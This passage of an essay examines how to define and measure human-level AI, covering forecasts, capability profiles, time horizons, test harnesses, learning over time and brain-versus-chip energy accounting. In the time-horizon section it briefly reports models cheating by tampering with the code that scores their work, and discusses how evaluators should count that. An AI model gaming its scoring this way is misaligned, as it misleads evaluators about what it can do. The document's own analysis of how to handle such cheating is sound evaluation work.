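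These differences help explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's definition has a later median date in the table than HLMI, even though it is easier to meet in most respects. It leaves out physical work, accepts 90% of tasks and allows five times the cost, so machines that met the HLMI definition would meet nearly all of it. The most likely reasons for the later date are that different people answered and that the question was about when more than half of the panel would say AGI had arrived.

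The median date of 2050 is also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If we treat the median answers as one person's, the overall chance is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. Experts give a 75% conditional probability for 2065, which makes the overall chance by then roughly 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so it passes 50% some time between those years. The survey's definition of AGI is also not entirely consistent. A footnote describes AGI as beating the top human performance on most non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

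80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, thinks Metaculus's general criteria are too strict in one way and too loose in another. The model car test may keep a system that can already do remote office work from qualifying until robotics catches up. But no test covers long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. This criticism seems right, and the problem is common when people build a definition from whatever tests exist at the time.

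*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives an older meaning of HLMI, from Müller and Bostrom, as a system that matches an ordinary person in most professions. This is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI, on a similarly loose definition, has already arrived. The sample is small, and their answer doesn't contradict a median forecast of 2050 for a different event.

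### Levels and profiles

Forecasts need a yes-or-no criterion, but researchers who want to track progress have tried to describe how good a system is and at what. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade performance and generality separately. A system is "competent" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. It may reach any of these levels in one narrow area, as a superhuman chess program does, or across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They grade autonomy on another scale, because a very capable system may still work only as a tool under close direction. The framework gives useful names to thresholds but includes no set of tests, so two people can put the same system at different levels.

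*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides the abilities required into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. The domains are adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together across people.

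| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
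| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy out a passage | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain splits into narrower abilities. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding what other people know, half marks for working out hidden rules from examples, and no marks for adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting game where the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

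The tasks are descriptions with examples, and people grade the answers by hand. Graders can always write new questions, which makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the test. However, two graders may give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and list several other limits: the examples are all in English, the knowledge questions are selective, and a full score represents a person who has mastered everything on the list, not an ordinary graduate. The scores are also a year old and a weak guide to the models of late 2026, although *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relies on them.

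The ten domains leave out abilities in areas such as smell, touch and movement. As *A minimal dynamical model* points out, one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues drop the six that are physical or sensory because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor ability half of its score for generality. A system with perfect scores on thinking tasks and no body would get 100% on the first scale and 50% on the second.

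Neither weighting follows from data. But leaving movement out of a specification of brain equivalence is hard to defend, because the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, is best known for coordinating movement. A tester could address the worry about motors by having the machine and the humans control the same robot arm.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to its levels, lists ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning and suppressing impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The list excludes speed, which counts for 10% in *A Definition of AGI*, because speed depends partly on hardware and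 network connections. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately.

Burnell and colleagues' main advance is their method of comparing machines with humans. They say earlier efforts lack robust human comparisons. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, sets its standard by describing a well-educated adult, not by testing a sample of them. Burnell and colleagues would give the machine and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of those people that the machine outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that no system has seen them in training, and an independent party should check them.

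So far this is only a plan. The published profiles describe hypothetical systems, and according to the paper, existing tests have large gaps in their coverage of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Turning ten scores into one verdict

An average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. On the scale of *A Definition of AGI*, a system with full marks in every domain but zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would be badly impaired by a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, likewise objects to weighting the domains equally, because a system that scores 90% on speed earns nine points towards "general intelligence" even if it can't retain anything new.

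Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to fix this with a family of averages that penalise low scores more and more heavily. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domain scores is the tenth root of their product. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull almost to zero. Fourati reports 58%, 16% and 0% for GPT-5 under these three means (his ordinary mean is a point above the published total). He averages the score over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

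The 16 is less informative than it looks because it depends on how Fourati handles a zero. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so the true geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is 0. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, the same profile would have scored about 39. His summary figure of 24% has the same problem. He notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which were between about 10% and 18%. But a good measure of general ability need not equal the score on one set of puzzles.

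An alternative to averaging is to require the machine to reach the human median in every domain. Burnell and colleagues include this among their example profiles. But most humans would not meet this standard for human-level performance. Half of people are above the median in any one domain, so if the ten abilities were independent, the share above the median in all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

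The real share is larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5. One can build such scores by drawing eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve for each person and subtracting the eleventh from each of the other ten. All ten results are positive, or above average, only if the eleventh number is the smallest. This happens one time in 11, so about 9% of people would pass. With a correlation of 0.3, the share is about 4%.

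Burnell and colleagues write that a system which lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If lagging means falling below the median, then under these assumptions at least nine in ten people would also fail to match it.

A low floor in every domain works better. If passing requires scoring above the 5th percentile of humans in each of the ten domains, about 60% of people would pass even if abilities were independent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and more would pass if abilities were correlated. A system with no long-term memory would still fail. The specification can also set a higher requirement for the average, to exclude a machine that is barely adequate at everything.

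### Time horizons and reliability

Profiles describe short tasks, and a system that answers short questions well may still fail at a project that takes a day. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer tasks with a time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

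A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The same model's 80% horizon on the same tasks was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which means that the odds of success follow a simple rule. If H is the 50% horizon and t the length of a task, then

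odds of success = (H / t)ᵏ,

where k describes how steeply success falls off. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Taking H as exactly 16 hours, the two published values give k ≈ 0.84. The same curve then implies a 99% horizon of only about four minutes. This is an extrapolation far beyond the data, and the lower bound on H makes it rougher still, but it shows why "can do a two-day job" and "can do the job reliably" are different claims. An office worker who failed at every second assignment would not last long. And in a project with five steps in a row, 80% reliability at each step gives about a 33% chance of finishing without a failure, and 50% reliability gives 3%.

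The choice of reliability level also affects forecasts. Claude Mythos Preview had passed eight hours at 50% reliability by May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both forecasts may be too cautious. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos's 80% horizon, which METR published while the survey was still running, was already nearly that long.

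METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks. Models also sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the code that scores their work. In June 2026, METR published three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring the cheating, and did not consider them robust.

How a tester scores cheating can change the estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that take people about ten hours each. It solves 45 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 35. If cheating counts as success, the model succeeds 65% of the time, and its 50% horizon is longer than ten hours. If cheating counts as failure, the rate is 45% and the horizon is shorter than ten hours. If the tester discards the runs with cheating, the rate is 45 out of 80, or 56%, and the horizon is again longer than ten hours. Discarding those runs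 can inflate the rate, because a model may cheat mostly on tasks that it can't solve. For a comparison with people, counting cheating as failure seems fairest, since an examiner would treat a human candidate the same way.

A time horizon can serve as a human-level threshold only if the specification includes people's success rate under the same conditions, since people also fail at some long tasks. The specification must also define which work counts, because self-contained software tasks leave out most of what an employee does in ten hours.

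### When the harness decides the result

A modern AI system includes a model and a harness, the software that manages the model's tools, memory and context during a test. The context is the text and other material that the model can take into account at one time. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. The system has to find its way through unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. Humans can solve all of them, but the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

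In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI says that Astra saturates the test. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

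If a specification required a score of at least 95% on this test, GPT-6 Astra would pass with one harness and fail with the other. Both scores are correct, but the standard harness is better for comparing models because it holds everything else constant. If the question is whether a complete artificial system can match people, the developer's own harness should count as part of the system, much as a brain's memory systems count as part of the brain. A developer must not decide what counts as part of the system after seeing both results.

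Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how its parts fit together. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that, if a better harness makes a system more intelligent, a person with a calculator is more intelligent than the same person without one. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but tests searching if it can use the internet. At a minimum, they require that human participants get the same tools as the machine. A spreadsheet or search engine then helps both sides, so the remaining difference is between the system and the people.

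### Learning on the job

Most of these tests use a fixed set of questions, which measures what a system can do on the day of the test but not whether it learns from experience. Employers keep people partly because they get better at their work. A machine and a new employee who both handle 70% of customer complaints correctly in their first week would score the same on a test that week. After three months of corrections, the employee might handle 90% correctly, while the machine still handles 70% and makes the same mistakes.

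Some of the definitions test learning. Metaculus's weak criteria limit how much a system may play *Montezuma's Revenge* before it has to master the game, and ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out new environments while acting in them. Both measure learning within a single activity, but neither tests whether the system still has that knowledge a month later.

The long-term memory storage domain of *A Definition of AGI* comes closer. A tester might ask for the grocery list from earlier in the day, the name of someone introduced yesterday, or a balance sheet in the format the team agreed on this week. One item checks whether the system keeps applying a correction without reminders. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on the whole domain.

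Developers can work around the problem by putting days of notes and documents into the model's context, or by letting it search a database of past conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention and aren't enough for work that builds on weeks of experience. They suggest that a better system might continually adjust its own weights, the numbers set during training.

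That objection confuses how well a system performs with how it stores what it learns. Human-level performance allows any method, including keeping notes, as people do. A system that relies on stored files meets the criterion if it learns its job as well as a person does, whether or not its weights change. If the filing system stops working after two weeks, a long enough test will show it. How a system stores what it learns matters for emulation, and the amount of energy it uses to learn belongs under energy.

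So a criterion for learning has to measure performance over time. The tester could give the machine and a group of newly hired people the same unfamiliar job for several weeks, with the same training material and corrections. The tester would then measure how performance changes from week to week, and apply the equivalence margin to the improvement as well as the final level. Early material should be tested again later, because Burnell and colleagues distinguish a failure to take in new information from a failure to keep it, and only a delayed test can separate the two. The tester should also check older skills, because a system that forgets its previous job while learning the new one has not learned the way an employee does.

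The developer must not change the system during the test. If engineers rewrite its instructions every evening after reading its mistakes, they are doing some of the learning. The specification therefore has to either count the engineers as part of the system or exclude them from the test, and the same rule must apply to anyone coaching the human group.

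## Energy use and how to compare it with a 20-watt brain

A human brain runs on about 20 W, while a single Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use to run language models, needs hundreds of watts. Watts measure only how fast something uses energy. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) objects that comparisons like this, which make the brain look far more efficient, leave out how much work gets done.

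A computer that draws more power than the brain can still use less energy on the same task. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, notes that a person needs about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer needs microseconds. An hour at 20 W is 72,000 J (a joule is one watt for one second). A 100 W computer would use 0.1 J even if it took a millisecond.

The brain uses much less energy to learn than a large language model does. Training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 MWh, according to *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, whereas a 20 W brain uses about 4.4 MWh in 25 years. An energy criterion therefore has to specify whether it limits watts, joules per elementary operation, joules per completed task or joules spent on learning.

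### Where the brain's 20 watts go

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the brain uses much of its energy to restore the balance of charged particles that this signalling disturbs. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) attributes 47% of signalling energy in rodents to the spikes themselves and 34% to the effects of glutamate, a chemical messenger, on the receiving cells. It attributes another 13% to maintaining the voltage of neurons at rest and 3% to recycling glutamate.

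Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, adapted this budget to the human neocortex, the folded outer layer that uses about 44% of the brain's energy. He estimated that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which supplies cells with energy. That is 3.3 times as many as in a rat, mainly because human neurons are larger and have more synapses. He then took the neocortex's measured glucose consumption and subtracted the energy used for everything except spikes. Maintaining resting voltages used 38% of the total, and functions unrelated to signalling, such as moving materials around inside cells, used nearly half, which left only 13% for spikes.

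That 13% supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each neuron, or one every six seconds. Even under extreme assumptions about how little energy a spike uses, Lennie's figure rises only to 0.94 per second. If a strong signal means ten spikes in a fifth of a second, the neocortex has enough energy for about one neuron in 312 to be sending such a signal at any moment.

Since most of the brain's energy goes to upkeep, hard thinking uses little extra. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review of brain scans that tracked glucose consumption and blood flow. A brain working on a task used only about 5% more energy than a resting one, a difference of roughly 1 W. Counting only this extra energy gives a figure about 20 times lower than counting all the energy the brain uses.

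The figure falls much further if only the energy used for computation is counted. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy used to combine signals within a neuron from the energy used to send them to other neurons. Their preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 W and long-distance communication at 3.5 W.

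Chips have a similar imbalance. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 J) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. A fair comparison includes communication energy for both the brain and the chip, or for neither. Comparing the brain's 0.1 W with a chip's entire consumption would be unfair, as would comparing the chip's additions alone with the brain's 20 W.

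### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp compares brains and chips by treating the arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation, like the multiplication of a signal by a weight in an artificial network. The brain's efficiency is then its average firing rate times its number of synapses, divided by its power:

0.7 per second × (10^14 to 10^15) ÷ 20 W = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

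Olin-Ammentorp used a survey of 170 AI chips, most of which fall below the lower figure. Some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it, and Olin-Ammentorp expects that the gap could close within a decade.

Computer chips may already match the brain's energy efficiency at peak performance. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, calculates about 25 trillion operations per joule for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which went into production in 2026. This is within the brain's range, but it is the manufacturer's peak figure. Memory access, network traffic, cooling and unused capacity reduce efficiency in practice, so Sharma assumes 1 trillion for real workloads on current hardware, which is below the brain's range.

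The brain's range is no more certain, because it reflects the tenfold uncertainty in the number of synapses and depends on the firing rate. If neurons throughout the brain fired as rarely as Lennie estimates for the neocortex, the range would drop to 0.8 to 8 trillion. Olin-Ammentorp also concedes that equating a synapse's complex chemistry with one multiplication is reductive. Engineers can use joules per operation to compare two chips running the same program, but the measure is a poor threshold for brain equivalence because nobody knows how many multiplications a synaptic event is equivalent to.

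### Deciding which energy counts

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, set out a more careful way of keeping the accounts. They start by drawing a boundary around the system and listing where the energy consumed inside it can go:

E_cons = Q_diss + ΔU_sys + W_out + ΔE_store.

Q_diss is heat released to the surroundings, ΔU_sys is the change in the system's internal energy, W_out is useful work done on things outside the boundary, and ΔE_store is energy stored for later. Suppose a warehouse robot consumes 1,000 J. It might do 150 J of work lifting boxes, store 100 J in a spring, gain 50 J of internal energy as its parts warm up, and release the remaining 700 J as heat. A server running a language model does no comparable mechanical work, so nearly all its electricity becomes heat and the other terms hardly matter.

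The boundary also has to include the energy used to prepare blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi show that a system with an unlimited supply of blank memory could in principle record information while releasing almost no heat. The system would look far more efficient than it is if the energy used to clear that memory were left out.

They then propose two measures in bits per joule, one for learning and one for control. The learning measure, "thermodynamic epiplexity per joule", is

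I(W_post; Z | W_pre) / E_cons.

W_pre and W_post are the system's internal states before and after learning, and Z is whatever there was to learn. The numerator is the number of bits the system has gained about Z. For example, a maze with 256 equally likely layouts has 8 bits of uncertainty. A robot that starts with no information about the layout and learns all of it using 4 J has learned 2 bits per joule.

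The control measure, "empowerment per joule", is the largest achievable value of

I(A; O) / E[c(A)],

where A is a sequence of actions, O is what the system's sensors register afterwards, and E[c(A)] is the average energy cost of the actions. A robot arm that can reliably reach 16 distinguishable positions has 4 bits of control. If each movement costs 2 J, it also scores 2 bits per joule.

These definitions work for mazes and robot arms, but nobody can write down Z for the real world, so Takahashi and Hayashi instead measure how well a model compresses text. They compare two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger uses 2.98 bits to encode each token (a word or part of a word) of a test text, and the smaller uses 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model saves about 4.5 × 10^8 bits. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10^9 J more, so the saving is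 about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

That result depends on the length of the test text, which is arbitrary. With a text of ten billion tokens, the same two models would score 1 bit per joule. The training energy is also an estimate based on an assumed chip efficiency, not a measurement. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the number depends on conventions, so they want every report to state them. The table lists the items in their checklist and the question each one raises in a comparison with a brain.

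| Item to report | Question for a comparison with a brain |
|---|---|
| Accounting boundary | Chip, server or whole data centre? Brain or whole body? |
| Energy balance | Does the system store energy or do physical work? |
| Baseline | Does idle energy count, or only the extra energy for the task? |
| Resolution and noise | How different must two outcomes be to count as different? |
| Time horizon and resets | When does the task start and end, and what is the system's state at the start? |
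| Time and throughput | How fast must the system work? |
| Method of estimation | How did the testers calculate the number of bits? |

By default, they recommend measuring total energy within the widest practical boundary, broken down into training, running, sensing, movement and idling. A specification of brain equivalence can use this accounting without their units, because testers can estimate a person's energy use and mark an exam after a lesson, but nobody can read the bits out of a person's brain before and after it.

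Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, also tries to reduce efficiency to one number. This metric divides a system's power by its weighted score on a list of tasks:

Φ = P / (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ),

where P is power in watts, each s is a score from 0 to 1 on one task and each w is that task's weight. Lower values are better. A 100 W machine that scores 0.5 overall gets 200 watts per unit of intelligence, while a 20 W machine that scores only 0.2 gets 100 and wins. A specification that used this metric would need a separate minimum score to exclude efficient failures.

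Perrier also derives a lower limit on Φ, assuming that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of operations that destroy information. The paper doesn't measure that proportion, the task weights or the wasted energy of any real machine. It ranks brain-inspired chips first, graphics chips second and ordinary processors third, but the ranking follows from its assumptions. Perrier leaves empirical tests to a later paper and says it is unclear how widely the link between intelligence and irreversible operations holds.

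### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp's most striking comparison uses words. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so a 20 W brain uses

20 W × 60 s ÷ 200 words = 6 J per word.

A 20-watt brain uses 12 J per word at 100 words a minute and 4 J per word at 300. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public benchmarks of 12 language models running on Nvidia chips, assuming two tokens per word. The models used significantly less energy per word than people.

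A separate estimate suggests this result is plausible but not certain. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh per token generated, depending on the model's size. At two tokens per word, that is about 0.7 to 14 J per word, so the largest models may use more energy per word than a person. The paper's mid-range figure of 1.8 J per token gives 3.6 J per word. The table shows how much the comparison changes with different accounting methods.

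| What counts | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Brain, only the extra 5% for an active task | 0.3 |
| Brain, total | 6 |
| Whole body at 100 W | 30 |
| Language model, mid-range estimate | 3.6 |
| Language model, with nine hidden tokens for every visible one | 36 |

The last row covers reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer. The user may see only a tenth of the tokens, but the chips use energy to produce all of them. If the number of tokens per word in the answer stays the same, the energy used per visible word rises tenfold.

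The machine's energy use should also include cooling, because the chips would overheat without it. Sharma puts the total consumption of a typical data centre at 1.2 to 1.5 times that of its computers. The human equivalent is less clear. Blood cools the brain as well as feeding it, so a tester who counts the machine's fans should arguably count the person's heart too. The tester could do this by using the whole body's 100 W, but that figure also includes digestion.

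Olin-Ammentorp argues that the baseline should be the brain's full 20 W, even though the brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating the body, because it can't switch those activities off. This seems like a fair way to count the energy, but it means that the brain is doing more work than the language model. A person who talks while walking through a crowd is also steering and watching for traffic, while the language model only produces text. A robot that did the rest would need energy for cameras, motors and several more programs.

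The energy used per word also depends on the task. The brain of someone who takes an hour to write a careful 500-word memo uses 144 J per word, 24 times the conversational figure. A model that generated nine hidden tokens for every visible one would use about 36 J per word on the same memo, which would make it more efficient than the brain if its memo were as good. Energy per word is therefore informative only when the brain and the model have met the same standard on the same task.

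### Why serving many users saves energy

A language model gets its low energy per word partly by answering many people at once. Its weights are too large for the fast memory next to the chip's processing units, so the chip has to bring them in from slower memory each time it produces a token. If it is working on several requests together, called a batch, it can load the weights once and use them for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

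E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b.

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to load the weights, and m is the energy that each request adds. Each request's share of the loading energy shrinks as the batch grows.

We can roughly estimate k for a model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each, or 100 GB of weights. An H100 reads its memory at up to 3.3 TB per second, so reading all the weights takes about 30 milliseconds of chip time, split evenly across the two H100s the model would need. At 500 W per chip, k is about 15 J. The table assumes that m is 0.5 J and that a word is two tokens.

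| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 1.3 |

With these numbers, the machine uses five times as much energy per word as a brain when it serves one request, the same amount when it serves six at once, and less beyond that. The true break-even point depends on the model and the chip. Olin-Ammentorp says that a data centre needs about a dozen users or more to spread out the energy used to move data. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token, and beyond some point they save almost no more energy, because m doesn't shrink.

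A brain works efficiently on one conversation but can't hold a hundred separate ones at once, so the specification has to fix the batch size and the maximum delay. A household robot that runs its own model has a batch size of one, and its developer shouldn't be able to claim the efficiency of a busy data centre for it. Testing with one user would be just as misleading for an online service that always has many.

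### Energy per prompt and per completed task

Measurements from working services avoid some of these assumptions. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh, or 864 J. That figure included the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, idle machines kept in reserve, and the data centre's overheads. Counting only the active AI chips gave 0.10 Wh, so the choice of what to include changed the result by a factor of 2.4.

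Google's figure for the median prompt is 864 J, which a 20 W brain uses in about 43 seconds. The median prompt uses less energy than the brain of a person who needs longer than that to give an equally good answer. A person could name the capital of France using about 20 J, but might need an hour, or 72,000 J, to summarise a long contract. Google's figure is a median over whatever people happened to ask, not a measurement on a fixed set of tasks, and prompts that trigger long reasoning will use more energy.

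Agents, systems that work through a task in many steps, use far more tokens than a single reply. Suppose an agent generates 200,000 tokens while attempting a programming task that takes a skilled person eight hours. At 1.8 J per token, the attempt costs 360,000 J, or 0.1 kWh. If it succeeds half the time, each completed task costs 0.2 kWh, because failed attempts use energy too:

energy per completed task = energy per attempt ÷ success rate.

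The person's brain uses 0.16 kWh in eight hours and the whole body uses 0.8 kWh, so the agent's energy use falls between the two. With two million tokens, the agent would use 2 kWh per completed task, more than either. These illustrative figures leave out the energy for reading files and earlier messages, which can be substantial in a long task. They also leave out the person's failures and the laptop that both may need. A 50 W laptop uses 0.4 kWh in eight hours, more than twice as much as the person's brain.

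### The energy cost of learning

Olin-Ammentorp charges human learning to the whole body, on the grounds that the body helps to gather the information. At 100 W, 25 years of life use

100 W × 25 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 22 MWh.

The brain alone, at 20 W, uses about 4.4 MWh over 25 years. Both this figure and the whole-body figure assume constant consumption, but actual consumption varies. Jamadar (2025) notes that in early childhood the brain can take up to half of the body's basal energy needs. This changes how the energy divides between brain and body, but training GPT-3 still used at least 45 times as much energy as the whole body does in 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp equates those 25 years of energy use with training a much smaller model of 10 billion parameters.

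The largest training runs now use tens of gigawatt-hours, according to Litowitz and colleagues. Ten gigawatt-hours would cover the first 25 years of about 460 people at 100 W each. One person therefore uses far less energy to learn than one model does, but the developer can copy the trained model as often as needed, while every new person has to grow up and go to school. If copies of a model trained on ten gigawatt-hours did the work of more than 460 people, learning would have taken less energy per worker for the model than for people.

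A specification can account for training energy by adding a share of it to each task. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that 60–70% of AI electricity in 2024 was used to run models and the rest to train them. If that split applied to a model that uses 1.8 J per token, training would add about another 1 J. The comparison would then depend on how much the model is used, because the training energy of a rarely used model is divided among far fewer tokens.

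Which energy use to count for the person is also disputable. Evolution shaped the brain that a baby starts with over hundreds of millions of years, and no one could put a figure on the energy that took. Parents and teachers used energy too. But the language model also drew on human effort, because it learned from text that millions of people wrote over their lifetimes. It seems best to leave the energy behind all this inherited knowledge out of both totals and to say so.

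The energy needed to learn something new is easier to compare. A brain can absorb a correction immediately and change only the connections involved. Standard training methods adjust all of a model's weights, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that nobody has yet found an effective way to select which of a large model's weights to update. A developer can avoid retraining by giving the model notes, but a machine that rereads its notes before every task uses energy each time. In a test of learning on the job, the testers could also record the energy that the machine and the new employees each use to reach a set level of skill. A 20 W brain uses 43 kWh over 90 days, counting nights because sleep helps to consolidate learning.

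### Neuromorphic machines and the SyNAPSE targets

Neuromorphic computers imitate some features of nervous systems, usually by sending spikes between artificial neurons that stay inactive until a signal arrives. Their designers hope to save much of the energy needed to move data by placing memory next to the circuits that use it.

The American defence research agency DARPA wrote an early specification for the field. Its SyNAPSE programme, which began in 2008, aimed for a machine with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use 1 kW and occupy less than two litres. The programme produced IBM's TrueNorth chip in 2014. Intel announced a much larger system, Hala Point, in 2024. The table also includes an IBM simulation on a conventional supercomputer, with figures taken from *AHaH Computing*.

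| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyNAPSE target | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 1 kW | Not set by these targets |
| TrueNorth (one chip) | 1 million | 256 million | About 0.07 W | Detected and classified objects in low-resolution video |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2.6 kW | Serves as a research machine |
| IBM's cat-scale simulation | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 2.9 MW | Simulated simplified neurons |
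| Human brain | About 86 billion | 100 trillion to a quadrillion | 20 W | Everything a person does |

Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would reach SyNAPSE's target of 10 billion neurons on about 700 W, but they would have only 2.6 trillion synapses. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take about 390,000 chips and 27 kW, not counting the energy for signals between chips. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* warns that a power budget has to include this communication, along with memory access and supporting infrastructure. About 780 Hala Points would also supply 100 trillion synapses, using up to 2 MW. Neither design comes close to SyNAPSE's combined target for size and power, but both use far less power than a conventional simulation. *AHaH Computing* estimates that simulating a human-scale cortex in real time on the same type of supercomputer would take over 7 GW.

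SyNAPSE's four figures are useful as a specification because anyone can check them with simple measurements. But a system with 100 trillion synapses set to random strengths could meet them. Even a working system built to these figures would not match the human brain, since it would have about an eighth of the neurons and use 50 times the power. A usable criterion would have to combine the power limit with a minimum performance on stated tasks.

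Some chips can recognise objects in video on less than a tenth of a watt, which is useful, especially in battery-powered devices. This is evidence of efficient vision on a narrow task. The power figure can't be multiplied up to estimate what a brain equivalent would need, because nobody has shown that enough such chips would together do what a brain does.

### Whether energy belongs in the specification

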